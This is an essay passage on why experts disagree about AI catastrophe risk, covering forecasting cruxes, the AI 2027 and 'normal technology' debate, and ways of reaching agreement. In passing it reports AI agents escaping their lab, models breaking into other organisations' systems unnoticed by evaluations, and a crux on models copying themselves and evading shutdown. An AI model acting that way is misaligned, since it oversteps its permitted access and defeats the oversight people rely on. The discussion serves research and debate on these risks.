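Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's estimate. FRI turned the most promising into forecasts, nearly all about events before the end of 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the value of a crux with a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks that some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates have to average out to the one she holds now:

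0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged less than 25%, she would already expect to become less worried, and she should lower her estimate today. So she cannot be sure in advance which way a good crux will move her estimate. The crux is valuable because its two possible answers would lead her to very different estimates. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, this crux is about 5% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was about as informative or more so.

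A question can inform one person without bringing two people's views closer. The best question for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, a group that evaluates AI models, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

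| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the abilities appeared, the pair would move further apart, because the news would alarm Yael and hardly affect Blake. The gap would shrink only if the abilities failed to appear, which both thought more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. A simple weighted average of the two possible gaps gives 21.7; the published figure appears to apply a percentage reduction from the logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best crux they found removes about one point. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 don't settle the question, because it requires all three abilities.

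Some of this follows from arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. But a much better crux is possible in principle. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk at 1% and 40%, but agree that explosive economic growth by 2030 would make extinction very likely and that its absence would make extinction very unlikely. Learning whether the growth had happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

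The real participants did not agree on what growth would mean. FRI asked how their estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were split. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near. A fact can settle a dispute only if people agree beforehand on what it would show. This fits the finding of Koçak and colleagues that disputes about existential risk are mainly about causes.

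People were also poor judges of what would change their minds. FRI asked participants how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. The median concerned participant said 37% after ten minutes' thought. When the question was worded more carefully and participants had about an hour to think, the answer was 17%, lower than the estimate without any incidents. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular new policies would have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because of how policymakers were responding.

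### Which outcome needs a long chain of events

The participants kept running into differences that had little to do with AI. A concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi described the main one as "default-success" against "default-failure". Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With five steps at even odds, the first calculation gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second a 3% chance of survival. The arithmetic is the same, so the result depends on which outcome a person expects if nothing special happens.

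Sceptics based their default view on humanity's long survival and how slowly most things change. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

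The two groups also trusted different people. FRI asked what participants would think if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the danger by 2030. The median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs at all. "They seem to think very differently to me," one of them wrote. The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. A change of mind by someone whose reasoning you trust suggests that good evidence has turned up, so this pattern isn't necessarily tribal loyalty. But it does mean an announcement by one side's authorities can widen the gap.

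Stating these assumptions did not bring the estimates together. Supporters of causal layered analysis could fairly object that FRI had asked for forecasts, so nobody spent the eight weeks on worldviews, let alone metaphors. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed the worldviews during the project but say a detailed study of them was beyond its scope.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of outcomes over a much longer period. "Severe harm" in the table means AI causes extinction, halves the human population, or reduces people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10.

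| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

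(The medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.) The sceptics evidently expected AI to become powerful eventually, but they thought the last few per cent of human tasks would take a long time to automate, robots would lag behind software, and companies would adopt new systems slowly. So the dispute is less about whether AI could do terrible harm than about how soon it could, and whether society will have time to respond. The timing matters in practice because someone who expects the danger around 2300 can reasonably leave much of the work to later generations.

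The survey revealed views that the sceptics and the concerned already held, so neither group had to change its mind to reach this agreement. Some of the agreement comes from the broader definition of harm. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over centuries, so neither side gives up much by agreeing about the year 3000.

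Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Most of the sceptics had taken part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which had 169 participants. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

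However, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, and experts had assigned 24.6%. Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the concerned group more about the speed of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about danger. In the 2023 project, the two groups gave AI only a 10% to 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and both said that success would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

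### AI 2027 and AI as normal technology

Two widely read texts from April 2025 set out opposed worldviews more fully than a forecast could. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and superintelligence follows. They expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual.

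Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that a lot has to happen between a laboratory result and widespread use. Developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn how to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and a more capable model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. They also think that people can control AI without solving alignment, by restricting what it can do. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems, but expects such restrictions to fail once AI is well beyond human ability.

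In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where the participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he and five co-authors revised until all six could sign it. The statement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement.

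The agreement depends on defining "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Both sides accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful, which states what would prove them wrong more plainly than most people in this debate have.

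The six also agree on policy. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not to give AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also want developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry. Both sides think rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

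Nobody's long-term view moved much as a result. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI slipped from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. But they attribute these changes to events and to improvements in their model, and don't mention Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments.

### How the shared predictions have fared

Some of the eleven points were predictions, and two have held up well. The six thought that AI might match or beat experts on existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and by late 2026 it had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. They also predicted that models would remain misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss. When Anthropic searched its own security tests, for example, it missed one of the four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems.

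Two other predictions have done badly. The joint statement described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that could not work alone for long. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The six also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that prediction failed more than two years before then, when AI proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. People often chose the problem and checked the proof, and mathematics needs no laboratory, so the prediction may do better in biology.

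Another prediction is still in dispute. The six said that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically, because something else would become the bottleneck. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and whether that counts as dramatic depends on the threshold. The six also suggested that AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, but it is too early to judge that.

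Both sides made the failed predictions, so the failures don't directly favour either. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they argue that AI's effects will be slow however fast the technology improves. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. By their own standard, METR's finding should make them somewhat less confident, even if hospitals and law firms are adopting AI as slowly as they expected.

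### Why a middle position is hard to find

Many readers have looked for a position halfway between the two texts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why this is difficult in a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Each text gives a coherent account of how technology changes society, so someone who takes some causes from one and some from the other may contradict themselves. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

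Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, methods and ways of reading evidence that support one another. The *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and sees the lack of an answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are worth writing only for people who already hold the *AI 2027* team's worldview. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, regards self-improving AI as a crux of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think the real limits on AI lie outside the system.

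The two sides disagree even about the present. People who think AI is spreading at unprecedented speed often cite a chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can try a product without changing how they work, and that nearly a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. They add that each side seems to grow more certain as data accumulate.

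A dispute about forecasting shows how people can miss each other's point. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events. Alexander objected that nothing about evolution would have pushed the human brain to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes tools and training, so the biology of the brain was irrelevant. The prediction is easy to test without settling that disagreement. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters roughly matched professionals, which is consistent with the prediction, but only narrowly.

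Narayanan and Kapoor are probably too pessimistic about the middle ground. Elsewhere in the same guide, they point out that their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap very little, and that a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. For example, someone could hold a coherent middle position by believing that most industries will need decades to adopt AI but that a laboratory could lose control of a model much sooner.

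They have taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations within a year, and report more success with these than with written rebuttals. Participants can ask stupid questions because they edit the recording before publication. Nobody measured whether these conversations changed any opinions.

### Agreeing for different reasons

One of FRI's sceptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. People who reason like this can support the same law without agreeing on the probability.

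In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such arrangements "incompletely theorized agreements". People accept a particular decision while they disagree, or keep quiet, about the principle behind it. One person may want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and a third because a rare plant might yield a medicine, but all three can vote for the same protection. Sunstein thought that these agreements let people with deep differences live together, and that they spare the losing side a rejection of their whole outlook.

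Sunstein's advice is almost the opposite of Inayatullah's. Causal layered analysis has a group examine its deepest assumptions in the hope of finding a way forward there. Sunstein would often have the group leave its deeper principles aside, because they are what divide it. The joint statement in Asterisk partly supports him. Its authors agreed on audits and whistleblower protection without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible. But they had first worked out each other's views in some detail, which may have helped them see which disagreements they could safely leave unresolved.

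Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers should make agreements of the kind Sunstein described. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, is roughly this sort of joint project. It covers bias and privacy as well as loss of control. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that people could lose control of AI, along with Narayanan and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, known for her work on civil rights and technology. The report sets out the evidence and records where experts disagree, but it recommends no policies, which makes it easier to sign.

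A public statement from October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from Bengio to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and presumably had different reasons for signing.

Such agreements can break down over details, because the two sides have different reasons for supporting them. A safety researcher and an ethics scholar may both want companies to report serious incidents, but they will want the definition of "serious" to include different things. An agreement may also collapse when one side's reason disappears. If alignment turned out to be easy, many people who support an off switch because they fear extinction would lose interest in it, even if it might still help against lesser harms.

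Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement at a much more general level in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people and AI to coexist that leaves people with meaningful agency, and an international security system that keeps rivals stable enough for anyone to build that coexistence. Yuan (2026), in a summary for Chinese readers with the same title, highlights the claim that neither of the main rivals, Washington and Beijing, wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

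Hardly anyone would object to Yuan's proposal, but as Sunstein pointed out, people can agree on an abstraction, such as equality, and then disagree about every case. Andreessen could take "meaningful agency" to mean the freedom to build, while DAIR could take it to mean the power to refuse and MIRI the ability to shut everything down. China and the United States may both want to keep control of their futures and still fear each other more than they fear AI. Yuan also describes a debate between only two camps, those who want rapid progress and those who see an existential threat, so it is unclear what the proposal offers the ethics camp.

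According to RAND's *Framing the Challenge*, the organisation's centre on the geopolitics of AGI wants common ground that "moves beyond definitional disagreements". But a shared definition of strong AGI made much of the agreement in Carlini's group possible, which suggests some caution about this aim.

### Evidence about the method itself

None of these people used causal layered analysis, so their experience is only indirect evidence about the method's central hope. The obvious place to look for direct evidence is Wahab's review of 292 studies. It covers which studies exist, their trends and topics, the most influential authors and journals, and where researchers have applied the method, but not whether any participants changed their minds.

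It does measure popularity, but even that is hard to interpret. The 292 publications have 6,105 citations in total, and more than a quarter of these go to two papers that present general frameworks for thinking about the future. One of them, by Inayatullah, includes causal layered analysis as part of a larger scheme. In 181 of the 292 publications, a single author did the work, usually with no co-author to question how they had sorted the layers. Wahab is technical director of Metafuture, the organisation behind Inayatullah's website, and so has some interest in the method's success.

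Inayatullah describes what people said in his workshops, but he doesn't compare their opinions before and after with those of a similar group that did something else. People who leave a workshop with a new metaphor may have begun to think differently, but they may also have worked out what the facilitator hoped to hear.

The closest controlled evidence comes from political science. In three experiments published in 2020, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied conversations between canvassers and nearly 7,000 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. When canvassers listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters, the voters became slightly less hostile towards these groups, and the effect lasted for months. Arguments alone, tested in one of the experiments, had no detectable effect. This supports Inayatullah's belief that stories can reach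 people whom arguments don't. But the experiments concerned feelings about groups of people, and a story might make a safety researcher warmer towards an ethics scholar without changing her estimate of the risk of extinction.

Researchers could test the method directly by pairing people who disagree about AI and randomly assigning each pair to either a layered analysis or an equally long discussion of premises and evidence. They would record each person's forecasts and preferred policies before the session, just after it and some months later. Judges who didn't know which session a pair had attended would rate how well each person could argue the other's case.

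The experiment would have to be far larger than FRI's. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people, where *d* is the expected effect in standard deviations. A modest effect of 0.3 would require about 180 people per group, and an effect as small as the one in Kalla and Broockman's first experiment, about 0.08, would require 2,500. Both numbers would be higher if partners influence each other's answers. Researchers should also include some forecasts they can check within a year or two, because two people can easily move closer together by both becoming less accurate.
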